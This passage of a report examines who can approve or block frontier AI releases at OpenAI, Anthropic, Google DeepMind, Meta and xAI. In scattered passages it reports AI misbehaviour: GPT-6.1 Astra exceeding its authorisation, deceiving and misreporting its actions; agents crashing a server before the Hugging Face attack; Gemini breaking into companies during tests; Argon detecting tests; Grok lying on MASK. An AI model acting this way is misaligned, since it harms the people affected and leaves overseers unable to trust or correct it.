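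OpenAI went through a similar process in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. This release relied much more on trust in the customers. According to CNA, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Approving each new customer is therefore a safety decision, and OpenAI plans to extend access to every approved customer in its programme for advanced security work.

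### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said the model had exceeded its authorisation, and it was also reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor. ITPro quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants models inside the company to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users.

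None of the stated reasons involves crossing a capability threshold. As far as outsiders can tell, the Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to hold the model back, and the company chose to do so for other reasons. This counts in management's favour, because a company that did only what its rules required might have launched it.

The choice was also easier than it would have been if leaving the fault in place were more profitable. Customers whose agents exceed their instructions and then misreport what they did will complain, and may cancel. Astra was already on sale, so the delay held back only an improvement to an existing product. The decision shows that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks to fix a fault that users would notice. It is much weaker evidence of how the company would handle a danger to people other than its users.

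Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the explanation, which suggests that safety staff had a large part in the decision. But OpenAI hasn't said whether she made the decision, recommended it or only announced it. It also hasn't said whether the Safety Advisory Group wanted to launch the model, or whether the board's committee saw the case. ITPro reports that the company would not say whether it planned to keep testing the model internally.

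OpenAI's later account of how models move from research to internal use and then to customers is also vague about the usual process. The company wrote in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The framework, however, requires the group to review each launch it covers. OpenAI may have chosen the looser wording because many of these determinations are too minor for the group. But that wording doesn't specify who approves a powerful model for use by the company's own staff.

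### Has the committee ever overruled management?

The Delaware attorney general emphasised in a statement on the restructuring that the committee could stop a new product. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter has since testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, its questions or requests for data before the final review had ended up delaying a model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

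This answers part of Weissman's complaint, because the committee has evidently changed the timing of releases. It doesn't show that the committee has overruled management when management still wanted to launch despite its objection. If management didn't resist the delays, it may have been willing to accept them anyway. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't identify the two models or say how long they were delayed.

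A lack of open conflict between executives and the committee is hard to interpret. Executives may know what the committee will reject and fix those models first, in which case the committee has influence without having to block a release. Or the committee may seldom ask the company to sacrifice much. A delay that made OpenAI miss an announced date or let a rival launch first would be better evidence of the committee's power.

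The two decisions of September 2026 don't settle who decides at OpenAI. The committee reportedly agreed with management on Astra. OpenAI itself held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody has reported that the committee forced it to. The clearest case of directors overruling management at OpenAI is still Altman's removal in 2023, which was not about a particular release and lasted less than a week.

Some important decisions may never have reached the committee. Not For Private Gain describes the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

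The people who made those choices were probably engineers and managers dealing with what looked like a technical fault. Nobody was asking to release anything, so none of the framework's seven steps would naturally have led them to consult the committee. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident, but has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

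### Toner's case against relying on trusted individuals

In November 2026, Toner argued against relying on trusted individuals. She had drawn a related lesson from her time on OpenAI's board. In a 2024 article for The Economist, she and McCauley argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

OpenAI's rules depend heavily on individuals. The chief executive has the final say and chooses his advisers. The committee's strength depends on who sits on it and how hard they press. People who worry about AI risk may find Christiano's appointment reassuring, but he could lose an argument with the other members, and the protection he provides would end if he resigned or the nonprofit's board replaced him.

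One objection is that every institution depends on people's judgement. Even a regulator has to employ someone who can read a safety report and is willing to stop a launch. No rule required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, so some person or group inside the company must have used good judgement. Strict rules might also have failed in June, when the responders apparently didn't understand what they were seeing.

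This is a good reason to want capable people in these jobs, but outsiders still have to trust people whose decisions they can't examine. If OpenAI published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation for each model rated Critical and the committee's response, readers could see whether the group and the committee had disagreed with management and who had prevailed. The agreement with California already requires an annual public report on progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first one to disclose when and how the committee has delayed or halted a model.

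## Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's top managers decide whether to release a model. An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the company's directors, but no published rule lets it approve or block a particular model. Outsiders know about these powers mainly from Anthropic's safety framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy) and the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

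### Who approves a release

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the version in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a release went through four steps:

1. Staff tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report on whether it had reached a threshold.
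2. If it had, they wrote a second report on whether the safeguards were strong enough.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of putting the policy into practice, made the final decision.
4. If they decided to go ahead, they first sent their decision and the evidence to the board and the Trust.

The fourth step gave directors and trustees a chance to object, but the policy didn't require their consent. The board's clearest formal role was to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust.

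Anthropic's online change log (2026) covers versions up to 3.3, from May 2026. It records no transfer of the release decision to the board or the Trust, so the chief executive and the officer presumably still make it.

The officer formally has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. But the first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, both co-founded Anthropic. A co-founder may know the models well and have the standing to argue with Amodei, but he isn't independent of management.

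The 2025 policy also let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the officer. If the complaint was about a launch, the officer would have been judging his own decision. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help if some of those channels lead to someone who didn't approve the launch.

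In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting them, but the company itself found them, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rule.

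### What version 3.0 changed

In the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

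The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. By April, it had met two of the roadmap's goals. One required it only to start a set of ambitious research projects, not to complete them, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The other was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

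One of Anthropic's reasons was that thresholds had proved hard to judge. AiNews reports that after two years under the earlier versions, the company was less certain about when a model crosses one. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet one threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

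The company also wanted to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions of the policy had tried to cover both at once, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The condition about a lead follows from the same thinking. If a rival is only weeks behind, a pause lets that rival take the lead and may not make the world any safer.

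The problem is that Anthropic may seldom meet this condition. Amodei himself says leads are short, and Anthropic decides whether its own lead is significant. The Tech Trenches blogger made a similar objection to Anthropic's June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

The old rule would have required a pause if a model had clearly crossed a threshold, and the new one may not. A defender of the new rule could fairly reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because in borderline cases, where nobody can say for certain whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company that wants to continue can conclude that it hasn't.

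Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, a freedom any company has. It also defined the threshold for AI research more precisely, as AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024.

METR's estimate from its months inside Anthropic comes close to this. It attributed enough of the speed-up to AI that AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. But METR measured only well-specified tasks, and its baseline may not be 2018 to 2024. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether such evidence means that it has crossed the threshold.

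### What the Trust can and cannot do

Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the Trust is meant to have five trustees. The Trust holds a special class of share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors who will fill a majority of the authorised board seats. It generally cannot vote on other shareholder matters.

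If the trustees learned that Anthropic would launch a model in a week and thought its filters were too weak, they couldn't order a delay. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, they can't dismiss Amodei directly either. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with people willing to use the board's ordinary power to instruct or dismiss a chief executive. Replacing directors would be a drastic response to one launch, and the model could be on sale before the new directors met.

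Since the end of April 2026, the trustees have also been able to take a milder step and request an external review of a Risk Report. Version 3.2 of the policy, which introduced this option, also lets them approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and requires the company to brief them regularly. Their approval is useful because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. But Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic has already deployed, so a review may come too late to affect the launch that worried the trustees.

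The Trust is therefore better suited to correcting management that has gone wrong over a year than to stopping one bad release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release, but the agreement with California doesn't let the committee choose the company's directors.

### The founders' share and the directors' duties

Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold voting power through a company they own, Founder LLC. Its single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the vote, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, would need two more founders to agree with them.

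Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in his blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. He writes that the number of these shares each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in disputes like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI.

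The powers divide as follows:

| Who | Chosen by | Power over a particular model |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive | Made the final decision under the 2025 policy, and presumably still do |
| Board of directors | The Trust elects a majority; the founders' share decides the rest | Can instruct or replace the chief executive |
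| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees | Can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but can't block a release |
| Founder LLC | The seven co-founders | None directly |
| Public shareholders | Anyone can buy shares | None |

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to the prospectus, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They don't have to put safety first. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

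A duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's gives directors a lot of discretion. A lawsuit against them would be hard to win whether they gave up a profitable launch for the public good or approved a risky one, provided that they had honestly weighed both interests. Delaware lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by a model couldn't sue the directors under it.

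Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's legal status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

The founders have a large financial stake, since each holds more than 240 million ordinary shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial incentive but doesn't remove it, because a founder may care a great deal about how much her chosen charities receive.

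### What a delay costs

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" at the company, but it also warned that safety measures could slow it down. Both can be true, since better behavior helps sell an agent, but the company earns nothing from the agent while its release is postponed. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, well before Amodei's essay made the delay widely known. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful of the delay, accepts that it was real because a company can be liable for false statements in a prospectus.

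Anthropic also described the opposite danger, that it could develop models too quickly to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that this was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

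How much a delay costs Anthropic depends on how much of its revenue comes from having the newest model. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Together, these figures imply that growth had slowed, since revenue must have more than doubled in the second quarter. He attributes the slowdown mainly to the models, because customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to recover after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. Some people blamed the season instead, but if Mowshowitz is right, a few months with a weaker model are enough to slow revenue growth noticeably.

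At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If holding back a new model for six weeks cost it a tenth of its sales in that period, it would lose about $0.8 billion. The company could easily afford that, since it had roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

Anthropic could not afford to fall behind for long. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $67 billion at the third-quarter pace. Two customers account for roughly a fifth of revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, so losing either to a rival with a better model would hurt.

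Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reads the core of the business plan as having Claude improve its own successors, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also took the document to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development unless the whole industry did. A month later the company announced some steps of its own, including the 14-day rule, so it has done a little more on that point than he expected.

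### The first Claude, held back in 2022

*Core views on AI safety* says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, and Anthropic began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that only users Anthropic had approved could use the first Claude, and that the general public first got access with Claude 2, in July 2023.

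Anthropic had neither a scaling policy nor a Trust in the spring of 2022, so the people running the company made this decision. The 2023 document doesn't estimate how much Anthropic lost by waiting. The loss was probably large, since ChatGPT became the product most people associate with AI, but nobody knows whether Claude would have had the same success if released earlier. Outsiders can check when each product came out, but they have only Anthropic's word that Claude was good enough to sell in 2022 and that safety was the reason for waiting.

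### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026, when Anthropic had a large business to lose, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and withheld it from everyone else. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Outsiders can confirm that the selected firms had the model while the public didn't, but only Anthropic knows whether it was ready in February. The size of the lead is also hard to check, because it depends on what rivals had in their laboratories at the time. Revenue still grew very quickly during these months, so the loss is relative to what might have happened.

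The restriction wasn't airtight, either. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

In June, Anthropic made models of the same class generally available, with safeguards. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 without those safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

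Anthropic had revised that threshold only two weeks before judging its own model against it. The revision, in version 3.3 of its policy, was meant to "better track the threat model of concern" and did not necessarily make the rule looser.

In May 2025, Anthropic had similarly amended a footnote so that its stronger security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, since a determined employee with wide access is very hard to stop. But if a company can change a rule just before it applies, the rule does little to constrain it.

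Suspending Claude Fable 5 after its launch was a different kind of decision, because customers were already using the model. A firm that has built a product on a model loses more when the model becomes unavailable than when it is released late. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that some capabilities might be discovered only after deployment, and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

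A suspension counts as a sacrifice for safety only if the company was free to keep selling the model. Outsiders who see that a model has become unavailable can't tell from that alone who made the decision or what choice the company had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes more generally that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious.

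### The hold on general release

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. He wrote that setbacks in launching models internally and to customers had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News. This pause is separate from the postponed pretraining run, which is for a model that doesn't exist yet.

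Three weeks earlier, on 9 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Tech Trenches describes the hold as covering "some newer models" until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. A hold on new releases doesn't withdraw the 9 November models, which came out before the announcement. Anthropic could also still give the newer models to selected customers, as it did with Mythos Preview.

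The hold therefore costs Anthropic the extra revenue the newer models would have earned over the ones already on sale. Anthropic's current products may be strong enough to keep most of its customers for a while, but the hold will become far more expensive if a rival releases something much better in January.

The share price isn't much help in estimating the cost. Anthropic listed on 19 November in an $81 billion offering. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement. The stock rose on 30 November, but MSCI added it to its global stock indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote.

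Amodei announced the hold, and Scripps News' account mentions neither the board nor the Trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have made the decision themselves, or the directors may have discussed it for weeks. To check the hold properly, an outsider would need to know which models it covers, when it began and how good the classifiers must be for it to end. An embedded evaluator could find out the first two, but could verify the third only if Anthropic had set a standard before the hold began.

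### Restraint or unchecked discretion

Amodei believes the record supports his strategy. He writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He thinks a company that behaves responsibly can lead others to do the same, because recruits and customers notice, and that this works better when that company is ahead. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

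The evidence for his view is fairly good. Anthropic says it kept Mythos from the public for four months. Its revenue was doubling in a single quarter at the time. It has also continued to delay models since February, when it dropped the rule that might have required such delays. A company that cared only about money would probably have released Mythos sooner and justified the decision as responsible.

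Critics say Anthropic decides everything for itself. In each of these cases, as far as outsiders can tell, the managers who chose the delay also chose how long it would last and what they would say about its cost. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic has tended to issue its warnings about danger this year close to a product launch or a financing event, though the blogger admits he can't prove the timing was deliberate. This is the weakest part of the criticism, because Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost anything it published would fall close to one or the other.

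No one outside Anthropic's management, whether on the board or in the Trust, is publicly known to have restrained one of its decisions. At OpenAI, by contrast, Kolter testified that his committee had requested delays. Anthropic's trustees may have influenced decisions in private, and if management shares their concerns, they would have little reason to intervene.

The two views are largely compatible, because Amodei's is mostly about what the company has done and his critics' is mostly about who could have stopped it from doing something else. The cases since 2022 are reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a loss when they themselves believe a model is dangerous, but almost no evidence about what would happen if they wrongly believed a model was safe.

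Because of the founders' voting power, investors couldn't vote Amodei out whether they wanted a faster launch or a slower one. He is therefore freer to wait than most chief executives of listed companies, but investors also couldn't remove him for launching too soon. The trustees could eventually change the board, but Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", so they might find it hard to challenge the founders on a technical question. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough of the founders have left, and the Class F share will eventually expire. He thinks Anthropic expects to have built the systems it is most worried about by then.

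## Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google has named a forum that approves its models. Meta's 2025 rules gave the decision to an unnamed "leadership team", and xAI's 2025 framework did not specify who decides. None of the three is known to have an outside body like OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Trust, so senior managers and whoever controls each company's shares seem to hold the power to overrule a release.

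### Google's unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets thresholds at two levels. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level if it could contribute to severe harm, and a Tracked Capability Level if it could contribute to harm that is "significant" but less than severe. At either level, staff build safeguards and assess the remaining risk. At the critical level they also write a safety case. Google may then give the model to outsiders only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the risk.

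The framework's governance section doesn't identify this function. Version 2.0, from February 2025, did give examples, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases". This is presumably the function the framework refers to. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Google's description doesn't name the forum's members or explain who could reverse its decisions.

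Safety staff might think a model's filters against cyberattacks are too weak while the product team disagrees. The framework mentions "escalation procedures" for such cases, but a member of the research organisation GovAI objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework doesn't explain how escalation works, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

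Whoever decides at Google has a lot of discretion. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, Google can consider the scope of a release, past incidents and the safeguards on other companies' models. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's model may add little danger. This reasoning makes sense for one release, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. OpenAI's similar rule at least requires a public announcement and safeguards stronger than the rival's.

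### Which internal uses need approval at Google

The framework only partly covers internal deployment. For misuse, which includes help with weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, Google requires approval before external deployment but not before its own staff use the model. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with malicious insiders. It also requires adequate protection of the model's weights, including during development.

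Google also requires approval for "high-risk internal deployments" if a model could greatly speed up AI research, or if it is aware enough of its situation and stealthy enough that Google can't rule out that it could undermine human control. Google may then require further safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring. The company can still continue developing the model without this approval.

Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May 2026, so a rule that controls only what outsiders do with a model wouldn't have prevented the break-ins. The stealth rule might have, if Gemini had reached that threshold and Google had classified the tests as a high-risk internal deployment.

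A more basic problem is that a model reaches the lower of the two thresholds for AI research only once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and development has sped up substantially from historical rates. By then, the internal use that the rule is meant to control has already had that effect. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, so the rule's effectiveness depends largely on how early those warnings come.

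### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of OpenAI's system cards. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, but experts complained to TechCrunch that the card contained too little information to judge the model's risks.

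In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that METR dates to a May 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

The late card shows that whoever approved the launch didn't require the card to be published first. Google said it had carried out the tests, so the delay isn't evidence that it skipped them. As with GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, the company's own label for the release determined how much outsiders learned about it at the time. "Experimental" is also a poor guide to risk when many people can use the model.

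### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google released its next major model more cautiously. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, it went first to selected cybersecurity partners through Google's Fairwind programme. Google vets participating organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it. *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian report based on the news agency AFP, adds that Google volunteered early access to the US government and planned to collect testers' feedback before a wider release.

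That release came on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu presented Argon on a page titled "now available for everyone". People on the free version of Gemini still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

It is unclear how much the two weeks of restricted access affected the release decision. Google had already announced which paying customers would get the model next, so the testers could probably have delayed the wider release more easily than prevented it. But Google hadn't committed to a date, so the people reviewing the feedback had more freedom than OpenAI's staff had before the launch of GPT-4o.

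The framework also permits a small release to trusted testers before Google completes its full assessment of dangerous capabilities, if the governance function accepts the risk. Google may or may not have used this exception for Argon, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so the first outside users had the model before the public could read the assessment.

Google's disclosure has improved a great deal since 2025. On the day of the wider release, it published a safety account by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google also published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. But he found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what the scores meant, and he thought Google had sometimes compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better.

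The card says that Argon's results in attack tests "satisfied required launch thresholds", but this didn't reassure thezvi. A required threshold can restrain the people who approve a launch only if they can't adjust it to suit the model. Google also couldn't rule out that Argon had reached some of the framework's thresholds. The model was much more likely than its predecessors to recognise that it was being tested, so the forum can rely less on its good behaviour in the tests.

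According to the safety report, Argon automates some parts of AI research but brings "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Digital Trends, citing Google's own figures, reports that Argon helped raise the amount of code that agents submitted inside the company by more than 35%, and that nearly a third fewer changes had to be reversed. Both claims could be true, because faster coding doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount if researchers are waiting for computing power or the results of long training runs.

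Two weeks later, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". He may have meant only the kind of help that Google had already measured with Argon. But Google decides when such help counts as a substantial acceleration, and the stricter rules for internal use depend on that decision.

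Carbon also went to selected cybersecurity experts first, and Google planned to add others from Fairwind's 650 partners gradually. Google's repeated use of this procedure suggests that it has become a practice. The framework requires a later version to be reassessed only if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 42.4% for OpenAI's Astra, so Google would have had good reason to reassess Carbon.

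In August, Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* reported that the flagship version of the latest Gemini model had missed a planned June launch and that investors feared Google was falling behind. The article gives no safety reason for the delay, so the delay is not evidence of caution. No published case shows the Launch Review forum stopping a model that management wanted to release.

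### Meta

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025, research and product teams reviewed a model's remaining risk, with specialists from other fields as needed. A leadership team then approved the model, asked for more testing or required stronger safeguards. The framework didn't name the leaders or give any other body the power to overrule them.

Meta's framework did restrict internal use. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. If the danger was critical and Meta couldn't reduce it, the company would stop development. But METR's comparison shows that the framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, so these limits did not depend on whether a model might escape supervision or speed up AI research.

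On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced these rules with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). It launched its Muse Spark model the same day. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model under the updated framework before deployment.

Meta evidently finished the new standard when it already had a model to assess under it. It may still have applied the standard strictly, and it published a safety report on the model, which some companies have not done at launch. But outsiders saw the standard and Meta's conclusion about the model on the same day, so they can't tell whether the conclusion influenced the standard.

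Fortune also describes Meta's "scaling ladder", in which the company uses each generation of models to validate the last before it trains larger ones. Each step gives Meta a chance to decide whether to go ahead with the next training run. Meta presents the ladder mainly as a way to check that its methods work at a larger size, but managers could also ask at each step whether the safeguards are ready.

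Later in the year, Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, cited the delay in September when he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from its own pause that month. Meta's delay is some evidence that it will hold a model back without being forced to, but it is a weak argument against a common slowdown, because one company's willingness to wait is little indication of what its rivals will do in the meantime.

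We also don't know who at Meta first asked for the delay, or whether Zuckerberg agreed at once. The delay would be a good sign of a safety team's influence if the team persuaded him despite his reluctance, but if he made the decision himself, it mainly reflects his own judgement at the time.

### xAI

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied on numbers more than on decision-makers. The company set two limits for deploying a model. It should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It should also lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe.

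In its framework, xAI planned to make individual employees responsible for particular risks, but it named no person or body with the power to approve or overrule a release. The framework's limits applied to deployment, with no separate approval step for use by xAI's own staff. In METR's excerpt, xAI says it "may utilize" these thresholds and procedures, which is weaker than a promise to use them.

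A numerical limit has an advantage over an unnamed committee, because a manager in a hurry can argue with a colleague's judgement more easily than with a score of 60% against a limit of 50%. But the limit has to be strict enough to matter, and this one allowed a model to lie in almost half of the tests. Grok 4 scored 43%, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, was less honest on this test but still passed with 49%.

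xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. There was no system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called the company's approach irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch and on the same day as the updated framework.

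Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card was also late, but Google already had a framework in force with named thresholds. xAI had published only a draft of its rules when Grok 4 came out, so people using the model that summer had no final standard and no results to compare with one.

In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image editing after X users had used it to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent and authorities in several countries had objected. This was the best-known test of xAI's controls that year, though the harm was far below the scale that safety frameworks are written for. The episode is still relevant to who can block a release, because xAI restricted the feature only after it had reached the public and caused an outcry.

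xAI's models have since fallen well behind the leaders. Hindustan Times gives Grok 4.7 a score of 34 on an index of general ability, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 for a recent Muse model. A weaker model probably adds less to what a sophisticated attacker can already do, so loose release rules matter less at xAI than they would at a company in the lead. They would matter more if xAI caught up, and the image episode didn't require a leading model.

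### How ownership affects who can say no

Google DeepMind is part of a large listed company, so its launch forum belongs to a management hierarchy. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure so that no single company would control powerful AI, and that Google ended the talks in 2021.

In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few direct reports, according to Reuters. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit's daily operations while remaining Google's chief AI architect. He reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive (Bonk, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*).

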